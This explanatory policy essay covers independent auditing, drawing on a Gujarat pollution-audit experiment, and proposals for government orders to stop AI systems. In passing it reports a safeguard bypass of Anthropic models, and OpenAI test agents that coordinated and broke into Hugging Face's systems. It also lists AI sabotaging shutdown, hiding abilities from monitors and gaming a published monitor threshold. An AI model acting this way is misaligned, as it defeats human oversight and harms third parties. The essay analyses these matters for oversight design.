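This grading is sensible, since it would be wasteful to hire an outside firm for every machine that could cause only minor injuries. But IEC 61508 lets a large company meet even the strictest level with an internal group, provided that the group's management and resources are separate enough. An assessment at that level is therefore not necessarily an outside review.

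The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, sorts them into three types by their ties to the items they inspect. A type A body has no part in designing, making, owning, using or maintaining such items. A type B body is a separate part of a company that does any of these, and it inspects only for that company. A type C body also belongs to such a company but may inspect for other customers, as long as nobody inspects an item they designed. For the vessel, a specialist inspection firm would be type A, the chemical group's central inspectorate type B, and a valve manufacturer's inspection service type C.

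The types reveal ownership ties well but financial ties less well. The standard forbids a body from letting commercial pressure compromise its impartiality, or paying inspectors in a way that influences their results. Yet a type A body may get all its income from the companies it inspects, and those companies can choose a different type A body next year. An experiment in India measured how much harm this arrangement can do, and what happened when a state pollution regulator and a team of economists changed it.

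### The auditing experiment in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the state's pollution board.

The scheme's rules included many safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and they could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly measuring the pollution at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about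 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before.

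Under the new rules, plants had to accept an auditor drawn at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

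Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, which made it possible to compare the two systems.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: repeat checks just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

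"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, which for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded that limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

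About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the average difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to about 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

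The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board warned of closure or cut off the electricity or water in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

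The experiment tested the reforms together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors' readings jumped when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that pay mattered by itself, but other things may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start to collude with the auditors.

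The same team's companion report for policymakers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives early results from a second trial, which doubled the board's own inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors recorded more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The team attributes this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

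### Would the same reforms work for thresholds?

The auditors in Gujarat compared readings with the state's existing limit of 150 milligrams, and nobody asked them whether that limit was right. A reviewer of the vessel has to ask whether 48 bar is the right figure, and no engineering college can answer that by taking a measurement.

But much of her work is factual, and the reforms carry over well to that part. A second engineer can time the same valves, count the same bypasses and look for the laboratory test that supposedly supports the rate of pressure rise. For the rest, a second team could work from the same records without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the two teams disagree over the fastest plausible surge, the operator and the regulator ought to know, though the disagreement doesn't make either team dishonest. Paying reviewers to agree with each other would be a mistake here,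 because it would reward them for guessing what a typical colleague would write.

A regulator could also test for dishonest threshold reviews by looking for a similar pile-up of results just inside the limit. With several hundred reviews of shutdown systems, it could plot how much spare time each one found. If many found a tenth of a second to spare and almost none found a tenth of a second too little, some reviewers or operators were probably adjusting their assumptions until the system passed.

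This only works where there are many plants, and the same is true of some of the reforms. With a 20% chance that any visit would be rechecked, an auditor in Gujarat who invented the readings on 15 visits had a 3.5% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, a firm that reviewed three AI models a year and falsified all three reviews would escape 51% of the time (0.8³). Bringing that down to 3.5% would require repeating about two reviews in three. A lottery also does less when there are few names in it. With four qualified evaluators, a company gets its favourite a quarter of the time, and the companies and evaluators all expect to deal with each other again.

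Reviewers also need time to learn complicated systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year when this learning takes a lot of work, as when an accountant learns a client's books. That seems right for a reactor or a frontier AI model, but a longer assignment also gives the reviewer and the operator's staff more time to become friends.

### California's plan to license and assign auditors

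AI evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, describe a milder form of the pressure on the Gujarat auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that does such tests, said at a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote the state's law on AI auditors, has heard evaluators say that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she said this made her wonder what they were not saying.

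These remarks deserve some weight because they come from an evaluator, and evaluators have little to gain by making their own work sound less reliable. However, the remarks don't show that anyone has softened a finding. The pressure he describes also concerns access, so it can affect an evaluator who takes no fee.

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to convene experts on strengthening its AI laws. One proposal he asked them to consider, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), was that an independent verification organisation should check on an ongoing basis that a model's emergency shutoff works. The panel had four members, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Newsom released its recommendations on 18 November. Three of them bear on independence:

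- The state should license independent verification organisations, and be able to revoke the licence of one that is not independent or expert enough.
- It should consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire their own.
- It should add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service.

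Gujarat had a form of licensing before the experiment began. The board certified auditors and could strike them off, yet 29% of readings were falsely reported as within the limit. The threat of losing a licence deters an auditor only if someone is likely to discover a bad audit, and nobody in Gujarat was checking. The threat may be weaker still in AI, where a state with a handful of qualified evaluators will hesitate to lose one. Licensing is still worth having because it gives the state a list of auditors to assign and a penalty to use when a repeat check finds something wrong.

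An official would also need clear grounds for revoking a licence. An earlier version of SB 813, California's law on verification organisations, had a usable list of grounds for suspending or removing an auditor. The Assembly's privacy committee summarised them in July 2026 as failure to follow the standards, material misrepresentation in a report, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence.

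Having the state assign auditors is the recommendation closest to what worked in India, but the panel asks the state only to consider it. The recommendations that CalMatters lists include nothing like the repeat checks, and the surcharge implies that companies would keep paying auditors. If the surcharge is a percentage of the fee, it might even backfire slightly, because it would add more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one and so give companies another reason to prefer the superficial one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would instead have companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. She compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed a pool, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

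None of this was law when Newsom published it, and the Legislature could not take up new bills until 7 December. In July 2026, six US House members from both parties proposed that the Commerce Department accredit auditors for the most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. This accreditation resembles California's licences, and by itself it would not determine who picks the auditor for a given model.

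### Is a state reviewer any more independent?

If the company doesn't choose the reviewer, the state usually does, and politicians have interests of their own. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to examine how the government might vet new AI models before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review body designed together with the companies under review would not be independent. She added that the federal government already had a centre for evaluating AI, which the same administration had reorganised and, according to industry sources, sidelined.

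The problem affects both parties. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he promoted his panel's recommendations on a visit to Washington. A governor might prefer a harsh auditor to look tough on AI companies, or a gentle one to attract their investment. The 2025 dismissal of a commissioner at the US nuclear regulator showed that even a body with its own statute can lose a member who displeases the president.

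The best protection against this is to leave as few decisions as possible to officials. If the state assigns reviewers by public lottery, neither the company nor the governor can ask for a favourite. Parliament or Congress can fix by law the levy that pays for reviews, so that an unpopular finding doesn't lead to a smaller budget the next year. Reviewers can serve fixed terms that don't end with an election, and anyone who removes one early can be required to give reasons that a court will examine.

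Officials would still decide who gets a licence and so who enters the lottery, which means they could keep out known critics or supporters of the industry. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce this risk but don't remove it. However, political pressure on a licensing office tends to leave documents that journalists and courts can obtain, whereas a company that quietly hires a different auditor the next year doesn't have to explain why to anyone.

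### Former employers and future ones

More independent reviewers tend to know less about the systems they review. Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier AI work for the companies that build it, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Universities cannot match the pay, and academics who stay often depend on companies for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. A rule that excluded everyone with a past or likely future in the industry would rule out the best reviewers and leave very few others.

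Waiting periods are a reasonable compromise. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI could keep an engineer off reviews of her former employer for a year or two while letting her review its competitors. She might hope to work for a competitor she reviews, so a waiting period should also apply before she can take a job there. She might also be harsh on a competitor, so the report should list every reviewer's past employers.

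Team members also don't all need the same degree of independence. People with no ties to the company can lead the review and sign the conclusions, while recent insiders explain how the monitoring software works and which logs to request. In the vessel example, a retired shift supervisor could be very helpful in explaining the night shift, but would be a poor choice to judge the 48 bar figure after working with it for twenty years.

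Outsiders also know less when the operator shows them less. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, METR described its access in a 2024 evaluation as limited. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as their own safety staff. Having several groups also helps because a company that shuts out its most critical evaluator will have to explain why it kept the others.

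Anthropic made a similar proposal for legislation in June 2026. Evaluators would see the unredacted version of the company's risk report, use its most capable models, and receive reasonable answers to relevant questions. The requirement for reasonable answers is weak because someone has to judge what is reasonable, and under a contract the company will have a large say in that. A regulator could settle such disputes within a few days.

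Access to documents and models isn't enough if staff are afraid to talk to the reviewer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An outsider can't tell who is right, and a company does need to protect its secrets. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more guarded, unless they know exactly what they may tell a reviewer. Written permission to discuss safety privately with the reviewer would remove most of the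 doubt about what they may say. California's panel also wants to extend the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

If the reviewer's report goes only to the operator, as California's AB 1405 allows, outsiders cannot tell a timid review from a thorough one. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. The September letter asks companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control.

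Operators reply that people can game a rule once it is public, as Volkswagen did with the emissions test and Chinese shareholders may have done with the trading halt. If an AI company published the exact score at which its monitor reports a user for trying to make a weapon, some users would rephrase their requests until they scored just below it. An AI agent that had read the published score might do the same.

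The Gujarat case supports publication more than secrecy. The auditors' readings clustered just below the published limit, while the repeat checks did not, because auditors were making up numbers rather than because plants were adjusting their emissions to fall just under the limit. A secret limit would have been useless to a plant that was trying to obey it. The new rules reduced the cheating while the limit stayed public. Auditors knew that 20% of visits would get a repeat check, but not which visits, and this is a good pattern for deciding what to publish.

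How much to publish also depends on whether the thing being monitored can react to the threshold. Gas can't, so publishing a threshold of 48 bar does no harm, and the neighbours may find it useful. An AI agent might, but the company could still publish what its monitor looks for, how many real cases it misses in tests, how often it raises a false alarm, who reviewed it and what they found. It could withhold the exact score and the test questions, provided that the reviewer sees both, because keeping them from the public is much easier to defend when somebody independent has seen them.

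The operator shouldn't decide what is secret, because it could hide embarrassing findings by calling them sensitive. Anthropic's proposal deals with this better than most. Evaluators could not reveal confidential matters such as a model's architecture, cost or size, or anything that touches national security. Otherwise they could generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them. They would also have to discuss in their review whether the company's redactions to its risk report were appropriate, so readers would have an outside opinion on redactions they couldn't check themselves.

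### Should the reviewer's findings bind the operator?

Most outside reviewers in other industries can only advise. The advisory committee on American reactors cannot refuse a licence, and the NTSB has repeatedly asked the FAA for changes that the FAA did not make. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The pollution figures from Gujarat support her argument, since honest reports changed behaviour at the plants most at risk of penalties from the regulator.

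There are also good reasons not to let a reviewer give orders. She may be wrong, and a threshold that is too low also causes harm. If her decisions are binding, the operator will send lawyers to the meetings where engineers used to talk freely, and she will be tempted to report only what she can prove, whereas an adviser can write that she has a bad feeling about the sugar. People also lobby a reviewer harder when she has more power, so one with a veto needs stronger protection in every row of the table of arrangements than one who only advises.

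Making the review compulsory also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that without strong legal requirements, companies will test their models for show. Both concerns are plausible, but even a company that does only the minimum has done some review, and lawmakers can raise the minimum later.

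Gujarat's arrangement avoided much of this difficulty because the auditors had no power over the plants. They reported to a board that could cut off the electricity and had to answer for doing so. Britain's nuclear sites have a gentler version, in which a company that rejects its safety committee's advice must tell the regulator.

For the vessel, the reviewer would send her calculation for the double dose to the operator and the regulator on the same day. The operator would have, say, 30 days to fix the problem or explain in writing why it disagrees. If she believes that someone could die in the meantime, she could ask the regulator to decide immediately whether the plant may keep running. Her view of the right threshold would remain advice, but the operator would be required to show her the evidence and answer her report.

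## When may a government order an AI system stopped, and who reviews that test?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two AI models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The two were versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public three days before the order, had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

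The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. According to Perez, it did not disclose a specific national-security finding, publish the order or state its legal basis. His description of the order follows Anthropic's statement, so the company's side of the dispute is better documented than the government's.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

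Under the cost formula, if an attacker can get the same help from other models, withdrawing one model prevents less harm, so the government would need stronger evidence of danger to justify the order. But Anthropic was losing business while the order stood, so it had a reason to play down what the bypass could do. An outside reviewer would have wanted to test the other models to check the claim that they offered the same help.

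The government restored access in stages. It had loosened the restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. This case lacked most parts of the criterion for the invented vessel.

| Part of the criterion | What is publicly known about the June order |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Someone had demonstrated a way round the safeguards |
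| Threshold | No statement of how serious a bypass must be |
| Action | Cut off foreign nationals, which in practice meant everyone |
| Cancellation | No published procedure for appeal |
| Resumption | No condition published in advance |

The most serious gap is the missing threshold. People have found ways around the safeguards of many AI models, so if any bypass is enough, the government could withdraw almost any of them. The action also fitted the danger poorly, since Americans can use a bypass as easily as foreigners can. A classifier's success at blocking one bypass is little evidence that it will block others, so a reviewer would have wanted tests of similar methods before Fable 5 returned.

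### The criterion, the switch and the order

A reviewer of an emergency stop could examine the criterion, the switch or a particular order. For a pressure vessel, reviewing the criterion means asking whether 48 bar is the right shutdown pressure. Reviewing the switch means checking that the valves close, and reviewing an order means asking whether last Tuesday's shutdown was justified. Experts can review the criterion and the switch years before an emergency, but a court usually sees only the order, after the shutdown has begun.

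Passing one of these reviews is little evidence of passing the others. A government may have good grounds for stopping a model that nobody is able to stop, or it may use a working switch for a bad reason.

In June the shutdown was quick but crude. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, and it did so. But a drill beforehand would have shown that Anthropic could not cut off foreigners alone, and the government could then have decided whether a total withdrawal was worth it.

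Since long before AI, lawmakers have mostly focused on the mechanism for stopping a machine. In 1893, Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. The recent proposals would also give officials the power to order a stop.

### Comparing the legal tests

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, showed the bill in committee in late August. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

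California's proposal comes from the Government Operations Agency's November report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which also contains the state's plans for auditors. The proposal would need legislation, and *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the trade blog Bureau of AI, reports that the governor-elect intends to work with lawmakers starting in January.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act took effect in stages, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a later regulation revised the dates for several high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new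 dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so as of December 2026 companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident "has occurred" | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | None specified |
| Standard of proof | None; the secretary "determines" that the incident occurred | "Compelling evidence", in one press account | None |
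| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials | The person overseeing the system |
| When operation may resume | No rule | Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed | No rule |
| Legal status | Bill before the House | Recommendation | Law, but not yet applicable |

### Trying the Kill Switch Act on two real cases

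The bill's list of incidents is fairly concrete. The secretary may act if an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides an ability or action from a monitor, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct its developer did not intend. The secretary may also act in a "loss-of-control scenario", the last item on the list, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

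In every case, the bill lets the secretary issue an order only after the incident has happened. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds as if officials could act in advance. The phrase "credible risk" appears in a passage about milder measures that the secretary should consider making companies able to take, but not in the clause that lets the secretary issue an order.

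The difference is small for some of the listed incidents, since a system that has sabotaged its own shutdown may not yet have hurt anyone. It is large for the rest, where the order to stop would come only after the harm, as if the vessel's trip activated only after an explosion.

Nobody had shown that the June bypass caused any deaths or damage, and the reported problem was that users could get round the safeguards, not that the model resisted control. To act under the bill, the secretary would have had to argue that a model helping an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. If that argument works, the definition also covers a great deal of ordinary misuse. It might even cover a shopping agent that buys the wrong brand of coffee, because the serious examples in the bill illustrate the definition without limiting it.

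The second case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. Perez writes that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then compromised Hugging Face's systems. Lawmakers cited the breach in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

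The bill might not have applied to this incident, which began as a test, because it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents escaped, but it does not define "other structured testing". The bill also covers a company only if it offers the technology to outsiders and earns the required $500 million from that technology, which may not be true of a model still under test.

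Timing probably explains part of the problem, since the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The secretary could widen the definitions of covered companies and technology by regulation, and Congress could fix the testing exclusion by adding a sentence that ends it when a system leaves its test environment. An outside reviewer would have found these gaps in a day by applying the draft to a few recent incidents.

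### How much evidence should an order require?

Two other federal proposals would let officials act before harm occurs. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced the Frontier Act in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, which three House members published in outline on 19 November, would cover models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI wrote on 23 November that neither was law.

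It also objects that phrases like these are standards of judgement, not measurements. That is true, but nobody can measure a catastrophe the way they measure pressure. A legislature can instead list observable signs that should count as evidence, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and ask reviewers how often each has turned out to be serious. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to such a list than the other bills, but it treats the signs as incidents that have already happened. A better criterion would use the Act's signs to decide whether the danger described in the other bills is real.

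California's report seems to require strong proof. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, gives the standard as "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control. This wording is secondhand, and the word "compelling" matters because "credible" evidence would be much easier to produce.

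Suppose "compelling" means that officials must be 75% sure a catastrophe is coming before they order a shutdown. By the cost formula, the state would then be treating a missed catastrophe as only a third as bad as a needless shutdown, which is surely not what anyone intends. Any requirement above 50% has the same defect, because it implies that the needless shutdown is the worse error.

The rule makes more sense if the evidence has to be compelling but the danger itself may be uncertain. Officials might have excellent evidence from repeated tests that a model has a 5% chance of escaping human control this month. They could then be sure the risk is serious without being sure the disaster will happen. The part of the rule about losing control seems to allow this. The part about an imminent threat is less clear, and a legislature that adopts the recommendation should state, at least roughly,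 how probable the catastrophe must be. Otherwise a judge may take "compelling" to mean that the catastrophe must be likely.

### What Europe's stop button leaves open

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of a system and the people who supervise it. A government's powers to stop a system are in other parts of the Act. National authorities can require a company to withdraw a high-risk system from the market, and the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it.

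The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for. A general-purpose model like Fable 5 does not automatically have to meet Article 14, although a hiring system built on it might.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one for a stop button. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, providers do this themselves for most of the listed uses, such as hiring and education. An outside body, called a notified body, must assess some biometric systems, including those whose makers have not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing assessment for that product, which often involves an outside body.

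An outside body, where one is involved, can check that pressing the button stops the system, but Article 14 does not specify when someone should press it. Perez objects that the requirement also does not establish what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. These questions about the criterion are harder than the engineering. For example, an employer can easily stop a system that ranks job applicants, but still has to decide whether to suspend hiring, go back to reading every application, or use the existing rankings.

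### Who reviews what?

The proposals differ most in how they treat the switch.

| | Outside review of the criterion beforehand | Review of the switch | Review of a single order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | None required | Government checks after an order | Petition to the secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| California's report | None reported | Developers must show that they can shut models down; licensed outside organisations test models and report to the state | A court can suspend the order; the state's emergency office investigates afterwards |
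| EU AI Act | None specifically on when to stop | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for some others | National or EU courts, if an authority orders a withdrawal |

The Kill Switch Act requires companies to be technically able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. It gives the government 180 days to publish voluntary standards for doing so. But nobody has to test these controls before an emergency. After a company confirms that it has obeyed an order, officials audit it to verify that the order worked, although they also have a general power to investigate.

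California's plan is stronger here. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut them down. According to UA.News, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator could therefore learn that a company's switch is faulty and have it repaired before an emergency.

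None of the three has outside experts review the stopping rule before officials use it. Legislators and their advisers debate the rule, and federal agencies normally invite public comment on regulations. Public comment would help with the Kill Switch Act's definitions of companies and technology, but not with its definition of an incident, which is in the bill itself and which the secretary has no power to revise. California comes closest to a remedy because its emergency office would have to identify lessons and update its safety guidance after every shutdown order, so even a needless order could improve later ones. American exchanges must similarly examine every trading halt.

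Court review is more complete but comes late. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no test for judging the secretary's decision.

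On that timetable, Anthropic could have petitioned by 14 June and had an answer by 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 returned worldwide. A court that took two weeks would have ruled after that. California's version lets the company seek a temporary injunction while the order is in force. This would help more if judges could get technical advice quickly, because a judge who has a day to decide whether a bypass is dangerous will otherwise depend on engineers employed by the two sides.

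### Where could somebody pull the plug?

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes many possible places to intervene in an AI system rather than a single switch. These places, which it calls levels, range from the chips and buildings that run a system to the software and communications networks through which it acts.

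Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control of the switch and might not be the company that developed the model. The actions available at each level range from narrow to broad. On a network, the owner can temporarily block a single address or cut the connections between many addresses. In a data centre, the owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

Which action works depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through its normal interface, the company can block his address or restrict his account. If an agent has left its test environment without its developer noticing, owners who have never worked together may need to act at several levels. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever issues an order needs to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention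 and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the first of these can be the hardest. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The Kill Switch Act directs an order at "the covered entity at issue", and for those four days nobody would have known that the entity was OpenAI. An order to the owners of the networks the agents were using could have come sooner.

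Perez therefore proposes emergency authority at the level of infrastructure and a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agentic system at every site where somebody could halt it. That would have helped in July, but it also creates many more switches to check. A reviewer could start by asking for a list of owners and their telephone numbers, then calling a few of them at night to see whether they answer.

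Some AI systems have no owner who can stop every copy. Once a company has published a model's weights, the files that contain what the model learned in training, anyone can run a copy. Rep. Ted Lieu said the Kill Switch Act would not affect such models, according to his office. Officials could still order a hosting company to stop running its copy, but other copies would keep running.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

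Perez analyses a stop along four dimensions, which he uses to compare AI with escalators, process plants and railways.

| Dimension | What it asks | In the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can somebody interrupt? | Access for everyone, but not for foreigners alone |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop what? | The Commerce Department, on a legal basis it did not state |
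| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop? | A demonstrated bypass, of unstated seriousness |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger |

The last dimension is easy to overlook in legislation. Anyone can recognise danger on an escalator, but with a frontier model, the developer often knows the most about the danger and has the most to lose from a stop. A law therefore has to specify how far officials may rely on the developer's account and who else they must consult.

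Perez examined about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm to find out how often systems are stopped, and kept 1,213. Two language models from different AI companies coded each one separately, following a protocol he had fixed beforehand. In the second version of his paper, dated 4 October 2026, he reports that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents.

He also asked what was missing in cases where a stop would have been possible. For harms involving information, money or society at large, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and for agentic systems, which act on their own and worry legislators most, it was mostly the technical means to stop the system. This counts against relying on a law that only gives officials the power to order a stop.

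The 80% may be too high because the study starts from incidents in which AI did harm. If an engineer stops an agent before it damages anything, there may be no incident to record, so the true share of dangerous episodes that someone stops could be much higher than 20%. A short news report may also leave out that a company later switched the system off.

Using two language models as coders helps catch random mistakes, and fixing the protocol beforehand makes it harder to adjust the categories to suit the argument. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may misclassify a case in the same way. The judgement that a stop was possible is especially uncertain because it concerns something that did not happen. The contrast between missing authority and missing technology is probably more useful than the exact percentage, because gaps in the records are less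 likely to reverse the contrast than to change the percentage.

Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found little on resumption. He also found that none fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop or what evidence they must preserve. The Kill Switch Act does better than most on evidence because it requires a company to keep the model's weights and operating data after a stop order. Investigators could then study what went wrong, which is essential for deciding later whether a restart is safe.

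### Too blunt, too slow or open to abuse?

Businesses worry that a shutdown order could interrupt work unrelated to the danger, a concern TechRepublic raised about the Kill Switch Act soon after its introduction. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records could lose it because someone else used the same model to attack a bank. The worry seems realistic, since the June order cut off Americans to exclude foreigners.

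Both main American proposals try to limit how far an order can go. The Kill Switch Act requires action proportionate to the incident, and tells the secretary to consider slowing a system down, disabling a single ability or moving users to an earlier version. California's proposal would require the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. These are good rules, but officials can use a narrow measure only if the company has already built it. Reviews of switches should therefore test the narrow measures as well as the complete shutdown, and hospitals should practise working without the model.

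Another objection is that an official cannot keep up with software. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and the secretary must then consult two other officials before issuing an order. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run about 130,000 in those 15 days. California's experts would cut the state's own reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, which would still leave time for more than 17,000 commands.

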